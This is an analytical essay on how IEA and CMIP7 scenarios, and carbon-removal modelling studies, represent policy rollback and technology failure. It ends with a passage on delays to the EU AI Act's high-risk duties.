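Current Policies differs from Stated Policies in its assumptions about technology as well as policy. Gould writes that Current Policies generally assumes slow progress in overcoming technological barriers, while Stated Policies assumes that faster change is possible. Under Current Policies, a shortage of infrastructure, finance or administrative capacity holds back new technology. For this reason the agency now says that nobody should read the scenario as business as usual, the label it had used in 2020. The IISD's *Five Lessons From the IEA’s 2025 World Energy Outlook* calls it more pessimistic than business as usual, because technological progress stalls and governments fail to deliver. Even Atkinson and Sieminski accept that the two differ.

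The assumption has large effects. Under Current Policies, the world's power sector adds about 540 gigawatts of solar capacity a year until 2035, roughly the present rate, even though renewable additions set a record in 2024 for the 23rd year in a row. In the same scenario, electric cars never rise above their present low share of sales in India or the United States. Tighter laws could change both results, but so could cheaper panels and batteries under existing laws.

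Policy and technology can each go well or badly, which gives four combinations. The agency's two exploratory scenarios cover two of them:

| | Technology spreads faster | Technology spreads more slowly |
|---|---|---|
| **Governments carry out most stated plans** | Stated Policies: 2.5°C | No main scenario |
| **Governments stop at enacted law** | No main scenario | Current Policies: 2.9°C |

Dividing the 0.4°C gap between the two causes requires a result for at least one of the missing combinations. Suppose enacted law with faster technology led to 2.6°C. Failing to adopt the stated plans would then account for 0.1°C of the gap, and slow technology for 0.3°C. If the result were 2.8°C, the shares would be reversed. The same applies to oil, so the rise to 113 million barrels a day cannot be attributed only to governments failing to adopt their stated plans.

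Policy affects technology, so a defender of the agency could call the two missing combinations artificial. Resources for the Future's *Global Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) finds that maintaining the recent growth of wind and solar will probably require sustained policy support, and the agency lists "the absence of continued policy support" among the constraints on technology in Current Policies. But that is a reason to model the effect of policy on technology openly. Running the missing combinations would show how much of the technology survives when policy fails, which a government would want to know when deciding how hard to defend its policies.

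### How past Outlooks compared with events

Solar power is the best-known case of the Outlook's projections proving wrong. In questions and answers published with the 2020 edition, the IEA acknowledged that wind and especially solar had "far outstripped" many of its projections over two decades. It denied having underestimated them, arguing that each edition reflected the policies in place or proposed at the time and that governments later adopted stronger ones. Its main example was China, which greatly strengthened its solar targets after 2007. The new policies created demand, which helped bring costs down.

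This is a reasonable defence of the method, since a conditional projection is not wrong just because its condition was not met, but it is less reassuring for anyone who used the numbers. The cost of solar power has fallen by 90% since 2010, and panels made cheaper by Chinese policy are also cheaper in countries that did not change their own policies. A scenario that holds policy constant everywhere will miss that saving unless it allows for technology to improve without new policy. In this case, a scenario in which policies failed would have moved the projections further from what happened. The set needed a scenario in which governments did more than they had announced and technology spread faster as a result.

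More recent errors have been in the opposite direction. In the 2024 edition, demand for each fossil fuel peaked before 2030 under Stated Policies. A year later, gas demand kept growing into the 2030s, mainly because of changes in US policy and lower gas prices. The agency also cut its projection of US renewable capacity in 2035 by 30%. The 2024 edition had no scenario with weaker policies than Stated Policies, and one that included a US rollback would have been useful within a year.

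Policy failure affects the net-zero scenario differently. Its goal is fixed, so the agency must redraw the path after every year of high emissions. Peak warming rose from just below 1.6°C in the 2024 edition to about 1.65°C in the 2025 edition, and the peak moved from around 2040 to around 2050. The scenario still reaches its goal because steeper emissions cuts and more removal of carbon dioxide from the air make up for the delay. Atkinson and Sieminski quote the agency's admission that successive editions were "stretching feasibility to its limits".

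### The 2026 edition

The agency kept the restored scenario and the other two main scenarios in the Outlook it published on 19 November 2026. The restored scenario has its own chapter, *The Current Policies Scenario* (2026). Evans (2026), in *IEA* for Carbon Brief, reports that the main scenarios changed little from the previous year, even though the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz had caused what the agency calls the largest energy shock in history. The path to 1.5°C now overshoots to 1.7°C.

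The main addition in the new edition is a case in which governments respond more strongly to the crisis and demand for oil and gas falls more steeply. Beer (2026), in *IEA Sees Permanent Change in Energy Use, Mixed Prospects for Fossil Fuels*, counts five possible futures and finds only small reductions in fossil fuel demand in four of them.

The new case allows for governments that do more than they have announced, which fills the gap exposed by the solar record. The possibility that they do less is still missing, because Current Policies by definition assumes that every enacted law stays in place. The new scenario set for climate models, by contrast, explicitly includes a policy rollback.

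## The new climate scenarios and their explicit policy rollback

Every six or seven years, climate-modelling groups around the world run a coordinated set of simulations of the future climate. A group called ScenarioMIP supplies the future emissions and land-use figures for these simulations in a small set of scenarios. In April 2026 it published its scenario design for the next round, the seventh phase of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP7). In one scenario, governments weaken or abandon climate policies already in force.

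Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) describe how they chose the scenarios in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. They first met in June 2023, sent a draft to about 80 people late that year and opened a second draft to wider review in May 2024. The set had to be small because full climate models take a lot of computing time to run. It also had to range from policy failure to stringent policy, and each scenario had to be plausible, which the group defined as having a non-negligible likelihood. Teams with integrated assessment models, which simulate the economy, energy and land use together, then turned the scenario descriptions into numbers.

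### Seven paths for policy

- **High:** governments roll back their climate policies.
- **High-to-Low:** emissions follow roughly the same path as High until mid-century. Governments then cut them so hard that carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions reach net zero by 2100, meaning that removals from the air balance whatever the world still emits.
- **Medium:** policies stay as they were in 2025.
- **Medium-to-Low:** emissions follow Medium until 2040, then fall to net-zero CO2 by 2100.
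- **Low:** governments cut emissions fast enough that warming will probably stay below 2°C.
- **Very Low:** they cut emissions as fast as is plausible, so that warming exceeds 1.5°C by as little as possible and returns to about that level by 2100.
- **Low-to-Negative:** they start later than in Very Low, exceed 1.5°C by more, and then bring temperatures down by removing more greenhouse gas than they emit.

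The Medium scenario counts only policies that governments are carrying out. It excludes Paris Agreement pledges and net-zero announcements with no measures behind them, and it assumes existing measures continue after their announced end dates. The IEA's Current Policies Scenario uses nearly the same rules, and both lead to about 2.9°C of warming by 2100. Van Vuuren and colleagues warn against considering Medium the "most likely" scenario.

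The CMIP7 scenario set has no baseline without climate policy. Hausfather (2026) writes in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* that earlier sets used such baselines for comparison, whereas the new set starts from current policy and covers futures in which governments strengthen, weaken or keep it. This largely answers Ged Davis's objection that the IPCC's 2000 scenarios required readers to believe that no government would ever react.

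### How policy fails in the High scenario

Modellers were told to make emissions in the High scenario "as high as plausible". Van Vuuren and colleagues give several reasons why governments might roll back their policies. The public may stop supporting the energy transition because people oppose new wind farms near their homes or worry about fossil fuel jobs and national energy security. Renewable energy may also stop getting cheaper if the materials for solar panels, wind turbines and car batteries become scarce in some regions and hard to trade.

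The version chosen for the climate models adds a political story in which nationalism revives, regional conflicts and fears about competitiveness turn countries inward, and governments put up trade barriers. Climate change becomes a low international priority, and national and international climate policies collapse.

The modellers also tried a version with rapid economic growth powered by fossil fuels, which produced similar and often slightly higher emissions. They preferred the nationalist version because a divided world would find it harder to adapt to climate change, which makes that version more useful for studying damage. Their choice is therefore not evidence of which kind of failure is more likely.

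Like the other six scenarios, High also assumes that climate change does no damage to the economy, farming or ecosystems. One reason is that other researchers will use the results to estimate damage, and would count it twice if the scenarios already included it. The other is that integrated assessment models cover only some kinds of damage. The authors therefore judge High plausible assuming no climate damage, and acknowledge that this assumption matters most where warming is greatest. Damage could lower emissions by shrinking the economy or by alarming governments into cutting them. It could also raise emissions by leaving governments with less money for clean energy. The authors encourage modellers to produce versions that include damage, which would show whether High is still plausible when damage is counted.

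The High scenario also depends on higher prices or better technology making more fossil fuel deposits worth extracting. In it, the world burns considerably more fossil fuel than its known reserves, but much less than estimates of total resources. Reserves are the known deposits that companies can extract at current prices with current technology.

According to the paper, High is neither "business as usual" nor the no-policy reference for the other scenarios, but a "deep political, technological, and structural deviation from current trends". Subtracting Medium from High does not isolate the effect of a policy rollback, because the two scenarios also differ in their assumptions about population, economic growth, trade and technology. The IEA's scenarios have the same problem.

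High and Medium also come from different models. According to the data record *ScenarioMIP-CMIP7 IAM quantification* (2026), several models simulated each scenario, and the organisers selected one version for the climate models. A team led from the University of Maryland produced the selected version of High, and the PBL Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency produced that of Medium. Comparing the two scenarios within one model, with the same population and growth, would give a better estimate of a rollback's effect.

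### The worst case that people read as business as usual

The High scenario is less extreme than the two it replaces at the top of the range, RCP8.5 and its successor SSP5-8.5. In RCP8.5, published in 2011, CO2 emissions triple and coal use rises fivefold by 2100. Hausfather, Peters and Forster explain in *On the death of RCP8.5* (2026) that it was meant as a worst case. Its developers took it from around the 90th percentile of the scenarios then available without new climate policy. Some others in that group had total emissions as low as those in RCP4.5, a much milder pathway.

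Many people nevertheless presented RCP8.5 as the most likely "business as usual" future. They mistook an extreme no-policy world for a typical one, and they wrongly expected there to be no climate policy. Hausfather and colleagues blame the misreading partly on poor communication between the energy modellers who built the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them.

Criticism of RCP8.5 grew from 2017, when Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal to reach it. Van Vuuren and colleagues now call emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 implausible because renewables have become cheaper, governments have introduced climate policies, and emissions have grown more slowly. After their paper appeared, Donald Trump posted that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted that its projections were wrong, treating a worst-case scenario as a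 forecast that had failed.

Others have made the opposite mistake and credited climate action with the whole difference between RCP8.5 and the world's current path, about 1.7°C of warming in 2100. Hausfather and colleagues argue that the average no-policy scenario, at about 3.5°C, is a fairer baseline, and that progress in policy and technology has lowered expected warming by around 0.7°C. The remaining 1°C was never likely to happen. They add that nobody can know the true baseline, since it describes a world that did not occur.

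On these figures, the High scenario ends up near the middle of the old no-policy range. A rollback that starts now, combined with slow progress in clean technology, would lead to roughly the outcome that modellers in the late 2010s expected without climate policy.

### Emissions and warming in the old and new sets

Hausfather ran the final emissions data, released on 1 September 2026, and the older scenarios through the same simple climate model. The full climate models may give different results.

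| Scenario | Net CO2 emissions, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Median warming in 2100 (5–95% range where given) |
|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5 (old set) | about 7,600 | 4.6°C (3.5–6.2) |
| SSP3-7.0 (old set) | 5,140 | 3.7°C |
| High | 3,820 | 3.3°C (2.6–4.4) |
| Medium | 2,814 | 2.9°C (2.2–3.9) |
| High-to-Low | 2,566 | 2.8°C (2.1–4.0) |
| Medium-to-Low | 1,757 | 2.3°C (1.7–3.3) |
| Low | 673 | 1.8°C (1.3–2.7) |
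| Low-to-Negative | 384 | 1.7°C (1.2–2.5) |
| Very Low | 310 | 1.6°C (1.1–2.5) |

RCP8.5 reaches 4.9°C in the same model. It assumed lower CO2 emissions than SSP5-8.5 but considerably more methane and nitrous oxide. At the low end of the range, Very Low emits nearly three times as much CO2 as its predecessor, SSP1-1.9, because SSP1-1.9 assumed that emissions would fall rapidly after 2020, and they did not.

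The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. published a comparison in July, before the full release. *The Retreat Continues* (Pielke 2026) puts emissions at 7,380 billion tonnes in SSP5-8.5, 3,438 billion in High and 2,528 billion in Medium. These totals are lower than Hausfather's mainly because Pielke counts only CO2 from fossil fuels, while Hausfather also includes land use. Pielke's headline is that the highest scenario now has "less than half" the CO2 of RCP8.5, although he is comparing it with SSP5-8.5. High has 47% of SSP5-8.5's emissions by his count and 50% by Hausfather's. His warming estimates, about 3.4°C for High and 3.0°C for Medium, are each 0.1°C higher than Hausfather's.

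In *GCMagicc v1*, Meinshausen, Meinshausen and colleagues (2026) run a further check with a different climate model. Their median estimates of average warming over 2081–2100 are 4.5°C under SSP5-8.5, 3.3°C under High and 2.8°C under Medium.

Pielke also reports that emissions in High fell by about a fifth between the placeholder figures published in April and the final version, from 4,349 to 3,438 billion tonnes. A drop of that size should lower the warming noticeably, since High and Medium in the final set differ by about 1,000 billion tonnes and 0.4°C. Yet Hausfather and colleagues found about 3.3°C for High with the placeholder figures, and Hausfather later found the same with the final ones. Either other emissions made up the difference, or the two totals do not measure quite the same thing.

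### What the two delayed paths add

In the High scenario, governments abandon climate policy and never return to it. High-to-Low adds a failure path in which they change course after mid-century. Compared with High, this lowers total emissions by a third and warming by 0.5°C by 2100.

High-to-Low also shows why a single figure for 2100 can mislead. Warming that year is 2.8°C in High-to-Low and 2.9°C in Medium, so a rollback that governments later reverse looks no worse than frozen policy. But in 2100 the world still emits 34 billion tonnes of CO2 a year in Medium, while removals slightly exceed emissions in High-to-Low. Warming therefore continues in Medium and passes 3°C around 2110. The rollback is worse earlier in the century, and Meinshausen and colleagues find slightly more warming in High-to-Low than in Medium on average over 2081–2100.

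Medium-to-Low covers a milder failure, in which governments strengthen their policies too late to meet the Paris goals. It ends 0.6°C below Medium and 0.5°C above Low. This comparison is cleaner than the one between High and High-to-Low because Medium, Medium-to-Low and Low share middle-of-the-road social and economic assumptions, although different models produced the three scenarios.

High and High-to-Low start from different socioeconomic storylines. Van Vuuren and colleagues built High on the story of nationalism and regional rivalry. They set High-to-Low in a fast-growing world with strong technology and international institutions, where they judged that a change of policy would fit better. Because the two worlds differ from the beginning, High-to-Low does not quite branch from High in 2050, and the set does not show how a nationalist world that had dismantled its climate policies would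 rebuild them.

The paper suggests that governments in High-to-Low act because they have seen the effects of climate change, and it gives a similar reason for Medium-to-Low, along with cheaper technology. This explanation is awkward because the models leave out climate damage, so the damage in these scenarios is severe enough to change policy but does not harm the economy. Both recoveries also depend on removing large amounts of CO2 from the air, which may not work at that scale.

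All three scenarios that change course move to stricter policy. None has governments cut emissions for twenty years and then give up, so the set covers an early rollback but not a late one. Five of the seven scenarios reach net-zero CO2 by 2100. Treating the scenarios as equally likely would imply a 71% chance of reaching net zero, but that number reflects the climate questions the designers wanted to study, such as whether warming is reversible.

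### Why the authors gave no probabilities

Van Vuuren and colleagues consider other researchers' recent probabilistic projections of emissions valuable, but they declined to attach probabilities to their own scenarios because doing so requires choices of method and subjective judgments that are "not widely shared across the community". They expect the High and Very Low scenarios to be less likely than those in between, because they designed both to be at the edge of what is plausible. They leave any further assessment of likelihood to later research.

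This is a reasonable position for a group that must supply many users with one set of inputs. But the group already made a rough probability judgment when it excluded SSP5-8.5, because it had to decide that the likelihood of such emissions was negligible. It gives no numerical threshold for "negligible". The group admits that plausibility is subjective and that the future may fall outside its range.

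Meinshausen and colleagues note a drawback of the narrower range. Researchers often used the old extreme scenarios to represent unlikely but very damaging outcomes, and the new set does not replace them for that purpose. They agree that the old high end is implausible unless governments reverse their policies on a major scale and work against the economic forces that favour renewables.

Without weights, users can't combine the scenarios into an overall risk. Hausfather estimates that the chance of more than 4°C of warming by 2150 is about 60% in High and 25% in Medium. These percentages cover uncertainty about the climate but not about policy. Suppose, for illustration, that only these two futures were possible and that High had probability *w*. The overall chance would be

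0.60*w* + 0.25(1 − *w*) = 0.25 + 0.35*w*,

or 28.5% if *w* is 10% and 39% if *w* is 40%. Someone designing a sea wall needs a figure of this kind and will have to guess *w*.

Some commentators have begun to fill the gap informally. Pielke suggests using the range from Medium-to-Low to Medium as a baseline and, like the scenario paper, warns against treating High as one. His range stops at frozen policy, so it excludes rollback. Hausfather thinks governments will probably keep strengthening their policies, as they have for two decades, but notes that the United States weakened its policies during both of Trump's terms. Neither gives a probability for a rollback.

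### Whether governments will approve a scenario of their own failure

The new scenarios will feed into the IPCC's next assessment report, expected in 2028 or 2029 according to Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios*. Governments sit on the panel and approve its reports. The economist Richard Tol, who has contributed to earlier assessments, argues that this limits what the scenarios can depict.

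Tol (2022), in *The IPCC and the challenge of ex post policy evaluation*, observes that officials will accept a warning that their plans are too weak, but are much less willing to announce that past policies missed their goals, made things worse or were corrupt. Most of the panel's members are developing countries, and a report that projected economic stagnation in parts of the world could look like an admission of failure by the governments responsible. Tol thinks this is why the scenarios show incomes growing quickly in poor countries and contain no wars. Independent researchers now build the scenarios, but he notes that many of them also hold key positions in the IPCC.

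Granger Morgan had made a similar complaint in 2006. Tol adds that governments let the IPCC report that greenhouse gas concentrations keep rising because the failure is worldwide and each official can blame another country. A particular carbon tax or subsidy has an identifiable sponsor, and Tol thinks the IPCC neglects evaluations of such policies for that reason.

Tol's best evidence of government interference concerns the IPCC's 2014 report. A draft summary explained why countries find it so hard to agree on binding emissions cuts, and government representatives cut the passage during review. This shows that governments remove unwelcome findings from summaries, but it is only indirect evidence of how researchers design scenarios. Some odd features of the scenarios also have simpler causes. For example, Tol blames poor contact between disciplines for the assumption that population growth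 does not depend on economic growth.

The High scenario partly addresses Tol's argument. It includes regional conflicts and the collapse of climate policy, so scenario builders can evidently depict failure. However, the failure is worldwide and the scenario's description names no government as its cause, which is the kind of failure Tol expected governments to accept. A scenario in which a named country repealed a specific law would be a harder test.

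Nappo (2026), in *Design principles for the IPCC emission scenario ensemble*, traces the problem to the IPCC's commitment to policy neutrality. The IPCC's working group on cutting emissions collects scenarios from research teams around the world and accepts any that cover certain basic indicators and match past observations. It sets no limit on how many can come from one model. This spares the IPCC's authors from making value judgments about whose scenarios deserve attention or which questions the scenarios should answer.

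In Nappo's account, the resulting collection has "missing variety", because it does not represent the full range of uncertainty, and "missing linkages", because it gives too little information about what global pathways mean for particular regions and countries. Both gaps make policy failure harder to study. If few teams choose to model a repeal, the collection will contain few repeals, and nobody is responsible for asking for more. Repeals also happen in individual countries, and a global pathway can easily obscure them.

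One reform he considers is a "structured ensemble", a collection assembled according to a design. He leans towards reform but warns that it is risky, because climate-economic modelling is politically contested and the IPCC depends on its position between science and government. ScenarioMIP already works to a design on a small scale. Its members decided that the set needed a policy rollback scenario and asked the modelling teams to produce one.

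## Climate models in which carbon removal is relied on and then fails

A climate plan can fail even if no government rolls back its policies, because the plan may depend on a technology that never reaches the necessary scale. *Confronting mitigation deterrence in low-carbon scenarios* (Grant, Hawkes and colleagues, 2021) reports that almost all scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C use carbon dioxide removal, which takes CO2 out of the air and stores it. The main methods in the models are planting forests, direct air capture (machines that extract CO2 from the air), and bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (burning plant matter in power stations and burying the CO2).

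### Why the cheapest path removes carbon late

Modellers usually give an integrated assessment model its climate target as a carbon budget, the total CO2 that the world may still emit. The model then calculates the cheapest way to stay within that budget. The IPCC's 2014 *Summary for Policymakers*, part of its Fifth Assessment Report, describes most of the models behind its roughly 900 scenarios this way.

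Within a budget, a tonne removed in 2080 makes up for a tonne emitted in 2030. The climate researchers Anderson and Peters (2016), in *The trouble with negative emissions*, explain that the models often assume perfect knowledge of future technology and give less weight to costs that fall later. Suppose that removing a tonne costs $300 in 2080. At a discount rate of 5% a year, that cost counts in 2030 as

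300 / 1.05^50 ≈ $26.

Any emissions cut in 2030 that costs more than $26 a tonne then looks like a waste of money, since the world could emit the tonne now and remove it later for less. The removal can't fail in the model, because the modeller has made it available at a known price. These target-seeking scenarios therefore assume that the technology arrives on time and that governments act.

Many such paths involve overshoot, which means exceeding a temperature limit, a greenhouse gas concentration limit or a carbon budget and later returning below it. The IPCC notes that overshoot involves smaller emissions cuts in the near term and faster, deeper ones later, and that it raises the chance of exceeding any given temperature goal. Some researchers also use "overshoot" for cases where the world exceeds a target and never returns below it.

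### Leaving a technology out from the start

The oldest way to test how much a plan depends on a technology is to run the model without it. For its 2014 report, the IPCC collected runs that each excluded or limited one technology and compared their costs with those of runs that allowed them all. The table gives the median increase in total discounted cost up to 2100, with the 16th to 84th percentile range in brackets. At a concentration of 450 parts per million (ppm), warming is likely to stay below 2°C.

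| Restriction | Extra cost at 450 ppm | Extra cost at 550 ppm |
|---|---|---|
| No carbon capture and storage | 138% (29–297), 4 scenarios | 39% (18–78), 11 scenarios |
| Limited bioenergy | 64% (44–78), 8 scenarios | 18% (4–66), 12 scenarios |
| Nuclear phase-out | 7% (4–18), 8 scenarios | 13% (2–23), 10 scenarios |
| Solar and wind at most 20% of electricity | 6% (2–29), 8 scenarios | 8% (5–15), 10 scenarios |

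Losing carbon capture and storage raises costs the most, partly because bioenergy can't remove CO2 from the air without it. The median increase of 138% comes from only four scenarios and is probably too low, because many models could not reach 450 ppm at all without the technology, and a run with no solution has no cost to include in the median.

In all these runs the planner knows from the first year that the option is missing, and can compensate by cutting emissions immediately. In a harder test, where the world delayed action until 2030 and carbon capture was also restricted, seven of nine models produced no path to 450 ppm, according to an IPCC passage quoted by the environmental group Bellona (2015).

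### Taking removal away in 2050

Realmonte, Drouet and colleagues (2019), in *An inter-model assessment of the role of direct air capture*, tested an unexpected failure of carbon removal in two models: TIAM-Grantham, which represents energy technologies in detail, and WITCH, which links the energy system to the wider economy. The carbon budgets for 2016 to 2100 were 810 billion tonnes of CO2 for a 2°C target and 220 billion for 1.5°C.

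Adding direct air capture made the early part of the path much easier. It lowered the cost of the last and most expensive emissions cuts by 60% to more than 90%. With a 1.5°C target, emissions in 2030 were about as high as they would have been with a 2°C target and no direct air capture. In the TIAM-Grantham model, the world's electricity mix in 2030 was almost the same as with no climate policy. To compensate, direct air capture had to grow from 1 billion to 30 billion tonnes a year in 20 years, with most of the removal coming late in the century. Global emissions were almost 40 billion tonnes a year when the paper appeared.

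For the failure test, the researchers followed these paths until 2050 and then stopped all removal. Emissions fell by a fixed 2% to 5% a year from then on, rates that some countries have achieved for several years running. Total emissions came out 600 to 1,200 billion tonnes higher than planned. The researchers took the climate's response to be between 0.8°C and 2.4°C per trillion tonnes of carbon. Since a tonne of carbon makes 3.67 tonnes of CO2, the extra warming is roughly

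- Low end: 600 / 3,670 × 0.8 ≈ 0.13°C
- High end: 1,200 / 3,670 × 2.4 ≈ 0.78°C

Realmonte and colleagues give the range as 0.15°C to 0.8°C, but they mention only "up to 0.8°C" in their abstract. The upper figure combines the largest excess of emissions with the strongest climate response. Using the midpoints of the emissions and climate response ranges gives about 0.4°C.

The paper attributes the extra warming to the failure of direct air capture, but the test also stopped bioenergy with carbon capture and the planting of new forests, so it shows what happens if every kind of removal fails at once. The fixed rates of decline are illustrative, and the researchers accept that countries might cut emissions faster in a crisis. But they leave out the possibility that governments expecting removal later will do even less before 2050 than the plan requires.

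### What each design measures

Let *A* be the cost of a plan that relies on removal when the removal works, *N* the cost of a plan made without removal from the start, and *F* the cost of relying on removal that then fails. The three costs answer two separate questions:

- *N* − *A* is the value of having removal as an option.
- *F* − *N* is the cost of misplaced reliance.

The IPCC's exclusion runs compare *N* with *A*, so they don't measure the effect of relying on carbon removal that then fails. A planner who never expected removal has replaced the coal plants by 2050, while one who did expect it still has many of them running and has used more of the carbon budget. The exclusion runs leave out this lost time, which would also cause much of the harm if an AI agreement suddenly collapsed.

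Somebody deciding whether to rely on removal needs all three numbers. If *p* is the chance of failure, relying on removal has an expected cost of *A* + *p*(*F* − *A*). That is lower than *N* only if

*p* < (*N* − *A*) / (*F* − *A*).

If *A* is 100 and *N* is 238, in line with the IPCC's median, and *F* is 400, a figure made up for illustration, the threshold is 138/300, or 46%. If *F* were 1,000, the threshold would be 15%, though the exclusion runs would be the same. The real threshold is lower in both cases, because a planner who prepares for failure can still use removal if it works.

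The distinction also limits what the 2019 test shows about the 1.5°C target. Neither model could reach that target without removal, so a cautious planner would have missed it too. Some of the extra warming therefore comes from the choice of target, and only the rest comes from relying on removal.

### Planning for removal that may not work

Grant and colleagues avoided this problem by using targets of 1.75°C and 2°C, which TIAM-Grantham can reach without carbon removal. They ran both designs in that model, along with a third in which the planner knows that removal might fail.

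With a 1.75°C target and a 5% discount rate, CO2 emissions in 2030 are 28.6 billion tonnes if carbon removal is certain to become available and 12.1 billion if it is certain not to. The average cost over the century is about 1% of GDP with removal and about 3% without it. Without removal, the cost peaks at 5% to 6% of GDP in the mid-2030s, but by the 2090s it is lower than the cost with removal. The gap in 2030 emissions is smaller at a 1% discount rate, with 20.1 billion tonnes emitted if removal is available and 10.7 billion if it is not.

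In the uncertain case, the planner learns shortly after 2030 whether removal will be available. If the chance of failure is 20%, the best plan for 1.75°C cuts 2030 emissions to about 12 billion tonnes, practically the same as if removal were certain to fail. This is because the model must meet the target whether or not removal is available, and after a decade of slow cuts it can't reach 1.75°C without removal. Even a small chance of failure therefore rules out a slow start. The probability would matter more if missing the target carried a large but finite cost. It already matters more for 2°C, which the model can still reach without removal after a slow start, although at a much higher cost. Across the runs, a 20% risk of failure adds 3 to 17 billion tonnes to the cuts needed in 2030.

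In the late-failure runs, the planner expects in every decade that carbon removal will become available in the next, but it never does. The world exceeds its carbon budget for 1.75°C by more than 400 billion tonnes and misses the target by about 0.3°C. The 0.3°C miss is a better measure of misplaced reliance than the 0.8°C from the 2019 test, because the same model can meet the target when the planner knows that removal is unavailable.

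Grant and colleagues also looked at the opposite case, in which a planner cuts emissions deeply without counting on carbon removal, which then becomes available. If the planner keeps cutting and also uses removal, warming in 2100 is only about 1.2°C, and the total cost is about 20% higher than under the plan without removal.

The 20% was an assumption. For a second study, *The policy implications of an uncertain carbon dioxide removal potential* (2021), Grant, Hawkes and colleagues asked experts how much removal is feasible and put the spread of their answers into a model. With high uncertainty, the model's emissions in 2030 were 10 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent lower. The advice in both studies was for the 2020s, and emissions have not fallen rapidly since 2020. The cautious plan for this decade is therefore almost impossible now, and the world is closer to the path that relies on removal.

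### Whether relying on removal is a gamble

Three years before the first of these failure tests, Anderson and Peters called removal technologies "an unjust and high-stakes gamble". They examined 76 scenarios likely to keep warming below 2°C and found that many included removing about as much CO2 as the world could still emit within that limit. The models typically assumed energy crops on one to two times the area of India, when only one large demonstration plant for bioenergy with carbon capture existed. They warned that if removal failed, poor communities that had emitted little would suffer most. Anderson and Peters supported research into removal, but wanted governments to plan as if it would not work at scale.

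Lackner and colleagues objected in a letter to *Science*, reproduced in Geoengineering Monitor's *Responses to: The Trouble with Negative Emissions* (2016). They saw no evidence that faith in carbon removal had delayed other action, since countries have an obvious reason to leave emissions cuts to others. They also cited integrated assessment modellers, whose work they took to show that the Paris targets require as many options as possible. The IPCC had similarly presented its scenarios as several possible routes to a target, and had warned that the availability and scale of carbon removal were uncertain.

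Anderson and Peters answered that fossil fuel use is considerably lower in scenarios with no carbon removal other than new forests. This is good evidence about the models, and the later experiments support it. It doesn't show that any government cut emissions less because of a scenario, so Lackner and colleagues were right to ask for more evidence on that point. But scenarios can explore removal without assuming that it works. A set that explored it properly would include paths on which removal fails, and in 2016 very few 2°C scenarios left removal out.

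The two sides have since moved closer. In the recent manuscript *Beyond doing both*, Markusson calls removal's contribution to climate policy crucial, but wants its role described as minor compared with that of emissions cuts. One way to enforce this is to set separate targets for cuts and removals, so that promises about one can't obscure a shortfall in the other. *Separating CO2 emission from removal targets comes with limited cost impacts* finds that this would not cost much more.

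### New estimates of the limits

*Preserving carbon dioxide removal to serve critical needs* (Shindell and Rogelj, 2025) examines 81 least-cost scenarios that overshoot 1.5°C and suggests that there is little removal to spare. In 78 of them, reversing the overshoot and offsetting hard-to-eliminate emissions would take all the removal that the world can sustainably provide. Many jurisdictions nevertheless let companies use removal to offset emissions they could have cut.

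If warming is higher than expected, more carbon removal may also be needed than planned. 10 New Insights in Climate Science's *Safe scale-up of CO₂ removal is needed to tackle hard-to-abate emissions* estimates a one-in-four chance of such warming on a path designed to stay below 1.5°C. Correcting for it could take up to 400 billion tonnes of removal by 2100, about double the amount in the IPCC's latest scenarios.

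Governments have promised much less carbon removal than the scenarios require. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on a June 2026 assessment, removal would have to grow from 2.2 billion tonnes a year now to 8.75 billion by 2050 to give the world a chance of meeting the 1.5°C target by 2100. *The CDR gap* (Lamb, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), part of that assessment, puts the difference between national pledges and scenarios that meet the Paris goal at 0.3 billion tonnes in 2030 and 5.2 billion in 2050. Even if every government kept its promise, removal in 2050 would therefore be less than half of what the scenarios assume.

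Carbon removal can fail for political as well as technical reasons. *Overconfidence in climate overshoot* lists a lack of policy support and business models, along with public opposition, among the likely obstacles. Direct air capture has few customers unless a government pays for it or requires others to, so even machines that work can remove almost no carbon.

Modellers have started to include some of these problems. The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal's *Paris-consistent CDR scenarios* describes three new scenarios that research teams built for the 2026 assessment, with explicit limits to protect nature. In one, governments follow their current pledges for ten years before moving to the highest possible ambition. This covers late action, but not the late discovery that removal falls short. *The climate implications of failing to manage carbon* comes closer by recalculating emissions and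 warming in existing 1.5°C and 2°C scenarios when removal delivers less than planned. In some of its runs, only removal on land underdelivers, which is a more ordinary failure than the total loss in the earlier experiments.

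## AI rules and commitments that were delayed, evaded or withdrawn

Most rules and public commitments on advanced AI date from 2022 or later, so forecasters have only a few years of evidence on how often they fail. Much of that evidence comes from the European Union's AI Act, US export controls on chips, the safety commitments that companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and two California bills. Parts of these policies started on time and had some effect, but others started late, were evaded or never started.

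### The EU's postponed duties for high-risk systems

The AI Act became law in August 2024 and regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Companies that make them must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. These duties were to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and, as SAIG notes, a year later for systems inside regulated products such as medical devices and vehicles.

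The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, mainly because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were not ready. According to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, the EU's member governments gave final approval on 29 June 2026. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first deadline. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, a delay of 16 months, and on 2 August 2028 for systems inside products, a delay of 12 months.

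The EU almost failed to agree on the delay in time. Tech Jacks Solutions, a website that follows AI compliance, had reported for months that the negotiations were stalling or collapsing, and had to correct itself when the two sides reached a deal on 7 May. Without a deal, the duties would have begun on schedule without the standards. A forecaster in early 2026 therefore had to judge both whether the EU wanted a delay and whether it could pass one in time, and the second was much harder to predict.

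The rest of the Act largely kept to its timetable. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the amendment did not change the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026. Bans on certain uses of AI had applied since February 2025, and duties for providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The Commission's power to enforce those duties, including by fines, began on time in August 2026. The amendment also strengthened parts of the law. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes new categories of prohibited AI and a larger enforcement role for the Commission's AI Office. The National Law Review warns companies not to mistake the amendment for a broad pause.

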